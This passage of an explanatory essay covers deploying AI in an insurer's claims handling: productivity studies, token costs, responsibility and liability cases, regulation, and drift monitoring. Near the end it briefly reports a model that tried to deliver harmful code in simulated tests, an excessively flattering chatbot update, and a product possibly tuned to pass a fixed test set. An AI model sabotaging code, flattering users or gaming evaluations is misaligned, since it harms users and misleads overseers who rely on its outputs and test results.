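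A randomised trial outside software illustrates their warning. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), 400 social scientists were offered the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Six months later, they had begun 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is short for academic work, so some of the extra projects may still produce papers. A university that counted only projects started would miss the lack of extra papers, and an insurer that measured only how quickly assessors open claims could make the same mistake.

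### Why workers report gains and firms do not

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier.

Both answers are opinions. In METR's (2026) survey, respondents put the value of their work at twice what it would be without AI, but METR gave reasons to doubt so large a figure. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind. The profit question is also a crude measure, since it counts a firm with a small gain the same as a firm with a huge one. But the share of respondents who reported a large effect, at least 5% of operating profit, also stayed level, at about 6%.

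Self-deception is therefore one possible explanation, but workers can also make real gains that don't raise the firm's output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of programming work at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all, assuming that all would otherwise have developed similarly. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

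Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. With agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. The same could happen at the insurer. If assessors draft decisions 30% faster but the one supervisor who has to approve them all is already fully booked, the drafts will wait in a longer queue and patients will get their answers no sooner, even though the insurer is paying for the model.

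The evidence on review is mixed, however. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects and found that reviews became faster and more permissive. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in projects without agents, so the agents were probably not the cause. The insurer should keep some teams on the old process for a while, or it will credit Product B with changes that would have happened anyway.

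Saved time also lowers costs only if the firm uses it. If Product B frees 500 hours a month and the insurer neither reduces paid hours nor gives staff other useful work, its wage bill stays the same. The comparison between $4.60 and $6.60 assumes that the insurer stops paying for the old process.

### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

The model's cost per attempt is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by their price. Token use has been rising while prices have been falling. Akka gives the example of GPT-5.6 Luna, whose price OpenAI cut by 80% in July 2026. Sista AI cites billing data from Ramp, which handles payments to AI vendors for thousands of businesses. Between January 2025 and April 2026, token use grew by 1,001%, to about 11 times its earlier level, and spending grew by 497%, to about 6 times. The average price per token therefore fell by about 46%.

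These totals may reflect both firms giving AI more tasks and firms using more tokens on each. Agents use a lot of tokens per task. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* examined 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026, which averaged about 58 model calls and 7 million tokens each.

One cause is that an agent's harness typically sends the model the record of all earlier steps at each new step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, a run of 10 steps sends 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens, and a run of 20 steps sends 210,000. Doubling the steps almost quadruples the tokens. Providers often charge less for text they have just processed, so the bill rises less steeply, but long runs remain disproportionately expensive. StudioMeyer reports that GitHub began charging Copilot customers by usage in June 2026 because a handful of requests could cost more than a monthly plan.

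About a fifth of respondents to McKinsey's survey said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Tokens are a small part of the insurer's total cost, and using more of them may be worthwhile. Doubling the tokens per claim at current prices would add $0.40, which pays for itself if remaining errors fall from 3% to below about 2.3%. Extra reasoning often lowered accuracy on the leaderboard, so the insurer has to measure whether errors fall that far.

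A fixed price per decided claim would protect the insurer from the cost of long runs. It would also give the seller a reason to switch to a cheaper model or reduce the model's reasoning, and the insurer would then pay for the additional errors. Under such a contract, the insurer should rerun its tests regularly, even when the seller has announced no change.

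## Deciding who answers for what a system does

A contract can settle whether the seller or the insurer pays for Product B's errors, but not who owes an explanation to a patient whose claim Product B wrongly refused, or whether anyone deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do.

### Whether learning systems leave a gap

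Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that machines that learn are different, because their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict how they will behave. He concludes that it would be wrong to hold these people morally or legally responsible. Society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

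This sets too high a standard for prediction. In the insurer's test of policy terms, Product B refused 18 of the 30 payable claims that depended on an exception to an exclusion. Nobody could have said which patients it would wrongly refuse, but the insurer can foresee more errors of this kind. If the insurer launches the product anyway, it is responsible for accepting them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the argument that the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This is plausible for someone who never had a choice, but a deployer usually decides how much control to give up. If less control always meant less responsibility, the insurer could reduce its responsibility by dismissing its reviewers.

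Matthias's argument is stronger when the seller and the insurer have both tested the product carefully and it still fails in a way they had no reason to expect. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then. The insurer can still owe the patient an explanation, a corrected decision and money, because these duties don't have to depend on anyone having behaved badly.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

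Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The research community EPIC explains that in a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

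*Moral crumple zones* includes the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant among its examples. In the 1979 accident, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators did make mistakes, but a public account that blamed only them would have left the misleading panel in place.

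The insurer's reviewers could easily end up in the same position. Their names are on the refusals, even if they have too little time to check each claim and automation bias makes wrong flags harder to notice.

Pressure from managers can also take away a reviewer's control. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes internal documents from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary whose algorithm estimates how long patients need rehabilitation. The company set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's estimates, and staff who missed it risked discipline. These employees may be formally allowed to disagree with the software, but they could lose their jobs if they do so often.

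A reviewer who has the full file, enough time and real freedom to disagree has no such excuse for approving refusals unread. To tell the two situations apart, an investigator needs to know what the reviewer could see and what happened to colleagues who overrode the system.

### Liability without a guilty machine

Some laws require proof of intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out that companies could escape liability under these laws when software causes harm, because current AI systems do not have intentions as people do. They propose objective standards instead, which judge conduct regardless of intent. They regard AI systems as technologies acting for people, so they think the law should apply to the people who design, deploy and use them.

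Courts already use objective standards. In a negligence case, a court considers whether the defendant took reasonable care. One test, which the US judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, treats leaving out a precaution as negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. In the test of policy terms, Product B refused 45 of the claims that turned on an exception, and 18 of those refusals were wrong. If the same share held in practice, *P* would be 0.4. With the earlier figures of $900 for a wrong refusal and $30 for a careful review that always finds the right answer, *P* × *L* is $360, twelve times the cost of the review. The insurer deliberately made half the test claims payable, so the true share may be lower. But review is worth its cost as long as more than one such refusal in 30 is wrong.

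Under strict liability, which commonly applies to defective products, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The rule differs most from negligence when an error happens despite reasonable precautions. Patients bear the loss under negligence, but the company bears it under strict liability, which gives the company a reason to look for precautions a court would not have thought of.

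The insurer also has a contract with the patient. If the policy covers a treatment and the insurer refuses to pay for it, the insurer has broken that contract, whatever caused the refusal. A patient with a straightforward claim may therefore not need a theory of AI liability.

Objective standards are less suitable where the law treats intentional harm more severely than accidents. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) suggest a set of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate the question of whether a system is a legal person from that of whose act its behaviour counts as. A replay that tests for intent might be useful evidence here. In the invented savings-target case, though, an employee wrote the line about the target into Product B's instructions, so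 a court could examine that employee's purpose without deciding whether Product B had one.

Other writers propose making agents legal persons, as companies are. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who considers this neither necessary nor sufficient. Nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies and rivers, have always worked through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Making Product B a legal person would not supply such an officeholder, so an injured patient could sue it but would find no money to recover and nobody to question.

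### Defendants who say that someone else decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. Jake Moffatt had booked two flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot had said that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page on the same website said that the airline did not accept applications after travel. The tribunal called Air Canada's argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

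The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not supply them, so that defence failed. It offered no evidence of the correct fare either, so the tribunal accepted the figure of about $380 that Moffatt remembered from a phone call. As Business Law Today notes, the tribunal is not a court, so the decision is a weak guide to what judges elsewhere will do.

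In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Workday says that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting candidates. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). No court has yet found that the software discriminated.

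Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the claim about age. In November Workday asked the judge to break up this group, arguing that for most of its members there is no evidence that the challenged features ever scored them. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak, because most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful anyway. The relevant comparison is between the rates for different age groups, but the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include age. Judge Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

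The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar defence in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA declined to explain the score in detail and said that the bank had made the decision. With some exceptions, EU data protection law prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that producing the score counted as such a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank would have been unable to. The court left a German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

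The ruling raises the question of whether the decisions of Product A's reviewers were more than a formality. In the invented example, they refused 442 of 650 flagged claims, but this does not show that they relied on the flags, since they might have refused the same claims anyway. The comparison with reviewers who do not see the flags would help an auditor answer the question.

### What the UnitedHealth case has established

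The lawsuit over naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, is the closest real case to the insurer's. Potter recounts that Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will stay by comparing them with about six million others. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors to refuse care. The company denies using the algorithm to make coverage decisions.

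The 90% error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes, according to Potter, from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of refusals were overturned when patients appealed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refused patients, that would mean about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with nothing known about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be much lower than 90%. Potter also reports that more than 80% of appeals succeeded across all private Medicare plans in 2023, so a high reversal rate is not unique to this algorithm. Still, a high reversal rate among so few appeals is a serious warning about relying on appeals to find errors.

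Federal Medicare law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims, including those for unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and unfair practices, according to AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. The claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs can therefore win without proving that the algorithm was inaccurate, if they prove that it replaced the people the company had promised.

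In March 2026, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over internal records, including documents about how the nH Predict algorithm works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how much the company expected to save. The company must also produce its AI review board's discussions, and the performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records of the staff who recommended how long care should last. Some requests reach back to January 2017, before UnitedHealth says it used the algorithm. The judge did not require the company to hand over the source code, the data or the underlying medical guidelines.

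The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, whether nH Predict replaced doctors. In an August brief, the plaintiffs sought damages partly by arguing that members overpaid for plans that lacked the promised review. They have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and under the court's May order the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

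### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications officials should check by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials did not learn why an application had scored highly. Many families fell deep into debt, but the model was only part of the cause. The authority also demanded full repayment for small mistakes, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this practice until 2019.

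The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Later that year, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. The state also promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and took years to process the applications. Neither a review of the model alone nor a review of each official's work would have covered both the model and the repayment rule. The families needed someone to stop the whole process, but for years nobody with the power to do so used it.

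### Rules in force and on the way

Most of the new rules place duties on companies without settling whether a machine can be responsible. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six US technology companies had also accepted deadlines for outside audits under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

| Rule | Main effect | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers must design systems that people can oversee, override and stop. Deployers must give oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, and keep logs for at least six months | Originally 2 August 2026; the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone this to 2 December 2027 at the latest |
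| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective products, including software, must compensate people for injury and certain other damage without proof of fault | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's AB 316 | Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that it caused the harm autonomously | Since 1 January 2026 |
| California's SB 1120 | Only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary | Since 1 January 2025 |
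| White House Accord | Six companies form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors; minimum standards for internal controls follow | 31 December 2026; 31 January 2027 |

A deployer in the EU should check the current text of the AI Act to see which date applies and whether the Act covers its system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, and public bodies' decisions about benefits. It does not expressly mention a private insurer's handling of claims.

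The Product Liability Directive would help only some of the patients whom Product B wrongly refuses. It does not cover purely financial loss, so an unpaid bill alone would not support a claim. A patient whose health worsened because a refusal delayed treatment might have a claim against the seller, but would have to show that a defect in the software caused the injury. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it does not comply. An insurer that substantially modifies the product may take on the manufacturer's liability.

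California's AB 316 removes one defence but does not make anyone automatically liable, so the seller could still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. The White House Accord applies to companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An audit of one of them would reveal little about the instructions and policy documents that the seller added to make Product B.

### Naming people before anything goes wrong

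For each kind of decision, the insurer should name the person who may approve it, the person who may stop the system, the person who corrects mistakes and the person who authorises compensation. These should be employees with deputies, not committees or departments, so that someone can act on the day. An invented allocation might look like this:

| Decision | Approves | Stops | Corrects | Compensates |
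|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a claim | Head of claims approves the rule, not each payment | Duty manager | Assessor | Insurer absorbs overpayments |
| Refuse under a policy term | Assessor with the full file | Duty manager | Senior assessor who did not approve the refusal | Head of complaints |
| Refuse as medically unnecessary | Physician | Medical director | A different physician | Head of complaints |
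| Change the model, instructions or cutoff | Head of claims, after new tests | Duty manager or medical director | Product owner, by restoring the old version | Head of complaints, if patients lost out |

Each person needs the means to do the job. The duty manager must be able to switch Product B off without waiting for the seller, and there must be enough staff to handle the claims that then arrive. The insurer can test this by stopping the product for an afternoon. The head of complaints should have a budget to compensate patients, so that they don't have to wait while the insurer and seller argue over a contract.

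The insurer also needs enough records to reconstruct a decision months later, when the model may no longer be available or may produce different output. The first five items below apply to each claim, and the last two apply to the process as a whole.

| Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| The file exactly as the system received it, including translations and blank fields | Whether bad input caused the error |
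| Versions of the model, harness, instructions and policy | Which product made the decision |
| Every tool call and result, and any handover between agents | Where the process went wrong |
| The output, with its score, cutoff or justification | What the system recommended |
| What the reviewer saw, for how long, and any change the reviewer made | Whether the reviewer had real control |
| Tests before launch, known weaknesses and the name of whoever accepted them | What the insurer could foresee |
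| Staff targets, overrides, appeals and compensation | Whether staff could disagree and patients got a remedy |

Product B's written justification cannot replace the other records, because it often leaves out what caused the decision. The contract should give the insurer its own copy of the seller's logs. Six months of storage may satisfy a legal minimum but would be far too short for a dispute like the one over nH Predict. Because the records contain medical information, the insurer should limit who can open them.

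### Following one refusal

In this invented case, a patient has surgery to repair scars from a car accident, and the hospital bills the insurer $6,200. The policy excludes cosmetic surgery except where it repairs damage from an accident. Product B recommends refusing the claim. Because the claim is over $5,000, the payment system holds the refusal until a person approves it. A reviewer approves it after five minutes. The patient appeals, and six weeks later a senior assessor finds that the exception applies.

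The investigation starts with the saved file, which includes the accident report on page 31. The insurer runs the file through the same version of Product B 20 times, and it recommends refusal 17 times. When the insurer moves the report to the first page, Product B still recommends refusal 16 times. Product B therefore seems to have trouble applying the exception, as it did in the test before launch. A one-off slip or a failure to find the report is unlikely.

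The reviewer's screen showed Product B's justification and the text of the exclusion, but not the hospital's records. The insurer allowed six minutes for the review. The reviewer could have asked for the records, but under the insurer's procedure that meant returning the claim to a queue and missing the daily target. Putting most of the blame on the reviewer would create a moral crumple zone. The reviewer would deserve more of the blame if the accident report had been on the screen and the reviewer had been free to take longer.

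The insurer bears most of the responsibility. Its head of claims approved the launch after seeing how badly Product B did on exceptions. Sending such refusals to a senior assessor with the full file would have cost $30 each. The insurer also designed the screen and set the target.

The seller had advertised that Product B understands the policy terms. It received the test results before launch and promised an improvement in a later version. The insurer therefore cannot say that the seller hid the weakness, although it may recover some of its costs if the contract guaranteed a level of accuracy. The case against the seller would be much stronger if its own earlier tests had revealed the problem and it had not disclosed them. The company that trained the underlying model made no promise about insurance exclusions, and the records contain no evidence of a fault in its work.

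The duty manager now sends every refusal under this exclusion to senior assessors. The insurer pays the $6,200 bill, and the head of complaints authorises another $340 for interest on a loan the patient took out to pay the hospital. Senior assessors then re-examine the 60 claims that the insurer refused under the same exclusion in the three months since launch. They find 14 wrong refusals, including this one. Only two of the 14 patients had appealed, so the insurer has to contact the other 12 itself.

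## Monitoring a system after launch for drift

The insurer knew before launch that Product B had trouble with exceptions to exclusions. Other weaknesses develop later, as clinics change how they bill, the insurer rewrites its policies and the seller replaces the underlying model. Each of these changes, known as drift, can make earlier test results out of date. Drift is hard to monitor because the signals available soonest contain the least information about errors.

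### What can change, and how soon it becomes visible

Data drift is a change in the inputs. A new hospital might join the insurer's network and send many more surgery claims, while each kind of claim is still as likely to be improper as before. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, mentions new treatment guidelines and new laboratory equipment as causes of drift in hospitals.

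Concept drift is a change in what the inputs imply. If dishonest clinics learn which billing codes Product A flags, they will switch to codes it doesn't flag. Product A will score claims with those codes as low as before, even though more of the claims are now improper.

The system itself changes when the seller updates the model, the instructions or the tools.

| What changes | Most useful signal | When it arrives |
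|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Share of claims of each type and in each score band | Within days or weeks, without any outcomes |
| What the inputs imply | Confirmed outcomes, for flagged claims and a random sample of the rest | After investigation, often months later |
| The system | Results on a fixed set of test claims | Within hours, if someone reruns the set |

Even input checks can be slow to detect drift if they average over a long period. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) tested a monitor with a 30-day window, using the start of the Covid emergency in Massachusetts as the date of the drift. The monitor missed 27 of the 479 windows counted from that day, but none of the 449 counted from 30 days later, when the windows no longer contained scans from before the emergency.

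### The population stability index

A common input check compares how a model's scores are spread now with how they were spread at launch. Divide the scores into bands, and write *p*ᵢ for the share of claims in band *i* at launch and *q*ᵢ for the share now. The population stability index is

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

The population stability index is zero if the share of cases in each band is the same in both periods, and every change in a share adds to it. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that values below 0.1 are customarily read as no substantial change, and values of 0.25 or more as a substantial one. The index becomes infinite if a band is empty in only one period, so analysts may need to merge small bands.

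In an invented example, Product A's scores have shifted upwards since launch.

| Score band | At launch | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 60% | −0.10 × ln(0.60 / 0.70) = 0.0154 |
| Middle | 20% | 25% | 0.05 × ln(0.25 / 0.20) = 0.0112 |
| High | 10% | 15% | 0.05 × ln(0.15 / 0.10) = 0.0203 |
| Total | | | about 0.05 |

The index is well below the customary alarm at 0.1. However, *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) points out that the customary levels have no statistical justification, because the size of index that chance can produce depends on the number of claims and bands. It describes a test that takes both into account. With *n* claims in one period, *m* in the other and *r* bands, the quantity

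*nm* / (*n* + *m*) × PSI

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *r* − 1 degrees of freedom if nothing has changed. For three bands, chance alone would push it above 5.99 only 5% of the time. With 10,000 claims in each period, the insurer gets 5,000 × 0.047, or about 234, so the shift is certainly real. With 100 claims in each period, the same index would give about 2.3, which chance could easily explain.

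At high volume, the test has the opposite weakness, because it would set off the alarm for shifts too small to matter. With 10,000 claims a month, any index above about 0.0012 is statistically significant. An insurer that tested 40 inputs every month would also get about two false alarms each time, even if nothing had changed. The index is therefore the better measure of a shift's size, and the test is mainly useful for ruling out chance when there are few claims.

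Neither can establish whether Product A's flags are still correct. In the same month, senior assessors confirm 98 of the 650 flagged claims as improper, down from 160 at launch. The flag cutoff lies inside the high band, and the number of claims above it has not changed. Precision has therefore fallen from 25% to 15%, with an approximate 95% interval of 5 to 14 points for the drop. An insurer that monitored only the index would have had no reason to act.

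### When outcomes come late or only for some claims

The drop in precision has two possible explanations, which call for different responses and can't be told apart from the flagged claims alone. If Product A still catches 80% of improper claims, there are now only about 122 of them a month, and the insurer may just have fewer to find. If there are still 200 a month, Product A now misses 102 of them instead of 40.

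A random audit of unflagged claims can help tell the two explanations apart. In a sample of 500, assessors would expect to find about one improper claim under the first explanation and five or six under the second. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends a similar audit for products that clear X-rays without a radiologist, with radiologists reading a random selection of the X-rays the product called normal. It warns against relying on reports of harm, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices. The audit gives a fair estimate only if the selection is random and the assessors judge the claims correctly. Reviewing 500 claims at $30 each would cost $15,000, so the insurer might spread the reviews over three months.

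Outcomes for flagged claims can take months too. If investigators close simple cases within 30 days but take much longer over suspicious ones, precision will look low in every recent month because they have not yet confirmed the fraud in the slower cases. The insurer should compare the precision of this month's flags after 30 days with that of earlier months' flags at the same point. That comparison assumes that investigators still work at the same speed and in the same order.

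While it waits, the insurer can estimate precision by averaging the scores of the flagged claims, if those scores are calibrated probabilities. This works under data drift as long as a claim with a given score is still as likely to be improper as before. Under concept drift, that likelihood changes. If the 650 flagged claims still have an average score of 0.25, the estimate will stay at 25% while the true precision is 15%. In medicine, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that signals in real time when confidence in a product's output is low. Such a signal can direct reviewers to doubtful cases, but someone still has to check it against real outcomes.

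The reviewers' everyday decisions are available at once for all 650 flags, but using them as a substitute would hide most of the drop in precision. In the test with planted errors, reviewers refused 80% of the improper claims and 64% of the sound ones. At those rates, they would have refused 68% of flagged claims at launch and would refuse 66% now, a drop of two points when precision fell by almost ten.

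Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome used to judge it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) examines this problem in hospitals, where a warning looks like a false alarm if clinicians respond by preventing the event it predicted. Product A has the same problem if a flag prompts a clinic to correct its bill before anyone investigates, so the assessors should judge each claim as the clinic first filed it.

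### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In this outside study, its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model generated alerts for 18% of patients, and about one in eight alerts was correct. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis (67%).

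Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong but disagreed with the company's definition of sepsis, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing records to identify cases and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted on it. A model trained this way learns partly to predict what clinicians have already noticed. The label was faulty from the start, so the case is weak evidence about drift, but it is much better evidence that hospitals used the model for years without checking it on their own patients.

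Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a newer definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it with their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits in four health systems. The old version kept running silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

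| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Precision at the cutoff that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The update was a clear improvement, but results still varied widely between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a cutoff of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A hospital that copied another's cutoff could therefore miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because the study's definition of sepsis required antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

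In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version. Hospitals say they monitor many of their models. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Healthcare Dive reports that 79% of these hospitals evaluated or monitored it after launch, although fewer did so for all or most of their models. The survey figures do not measure how good the monitoring was. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of radiology, says that monitoring often depends on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports.

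### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A language model can change suddenly, and a lower score afterwards does not necessarily mean it has become less capable. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy on questions asking whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took these results as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

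Narayanan and Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored 0%, though neither could tell primes from other numbers. In the programming test, the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running directly. That test did not check whether the code itself was correct.

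Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime to the test. On the new test, accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. They attributed the drop partly to the June version being less responsive to a request to reason step by step. The original figures had therefore exaggerated the decline, but a business relying on a prompt that worked in March would still have got worse results in June, even if another prompt could have restored the accuracy.

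A newer version can also behave much better. In simulated scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues ran in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in most runs, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model, as the two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show.

### Three checks on Product B

The insurer's contract should require version pinning, which means using a dated version of a model instead of a name that the provider can redirect to a newer one. The contract should also cover the seller's instructions and tools, and give the insurer time to test a replacement before the provider withdraws the old version. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow.

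Pinning cannot prevent every change. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three faults in the software that runs its models had lowered the quality of Claude's responses over several weeks, although the models' names had not changed. One fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The company's own evaluations had not detected the decline that users were reporting.

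The second check is to run a fixed set of test claims regularly. The insurer can use its 300 claims about policy terms. Suppose the seller offers an update with these invented results:

| What decides the claim | Right with the old version | Right with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| A single clause | 147 of 150 | 135 of 150 |
| Two clauses together | 84 of 90 | 84 of 90 |
| An exception to an exclusion | 39 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
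| Total | 270 of 300 | 271 of 300 |

The total has barely changed, but the new version handles exceptions much better and single clauses worse. Staff then read the single-clause claims that went wrong. In most of them, the new version has reached the right outcome but written "approve" where the payment system expects "pay". This is a change in behaviour that one line in the instructions may fix. If the new version had kept misreading the clauses after staff reworded the instructions, it would more likely have lost the ability to interpret them, and the insurer should keep the old version for those claims. The insurer can also run both versions on live claims for a few weeks and let only the old one act.

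A fixed test set covers only the problems its makers thought of. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, even though results from tests before its release had looked good. The set also becomes less useful when the policy changes or the seller tunes the product to pass it.

The insurer therefore also needs a random sample of live decisions, graded by assessors who do not know what Product B decided. Its monitoring budget of $4,000 a month pays for about 130 careful reviews. If 3% of decisions are still wrong after any review, as in the cost calculation, the sample will contain about four errors. An alarm set at eight errors would go off by chance about one month in 20, even if the error rate had not changed. It would catch a rise to 10% about 95% of the time, but a rise to the break-even rate of 6.3% only a little over half the time. Combining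 several months of results makes smaller rises easier to detect. A language model could grade more claims for less money, but the insurer would have to pin that model's version too and regularly compare its grades with the assessors'.

### Guidance from NIST and the FDA

Official guidance does not yet give alarm levels like these. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report based on three workshops and 87 papers. It distinguishes six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is dependable, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects. Rao, Keller and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods. Practitioners told them that it was often unclear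 what to measure, and what to do once a monitor found something unusual.

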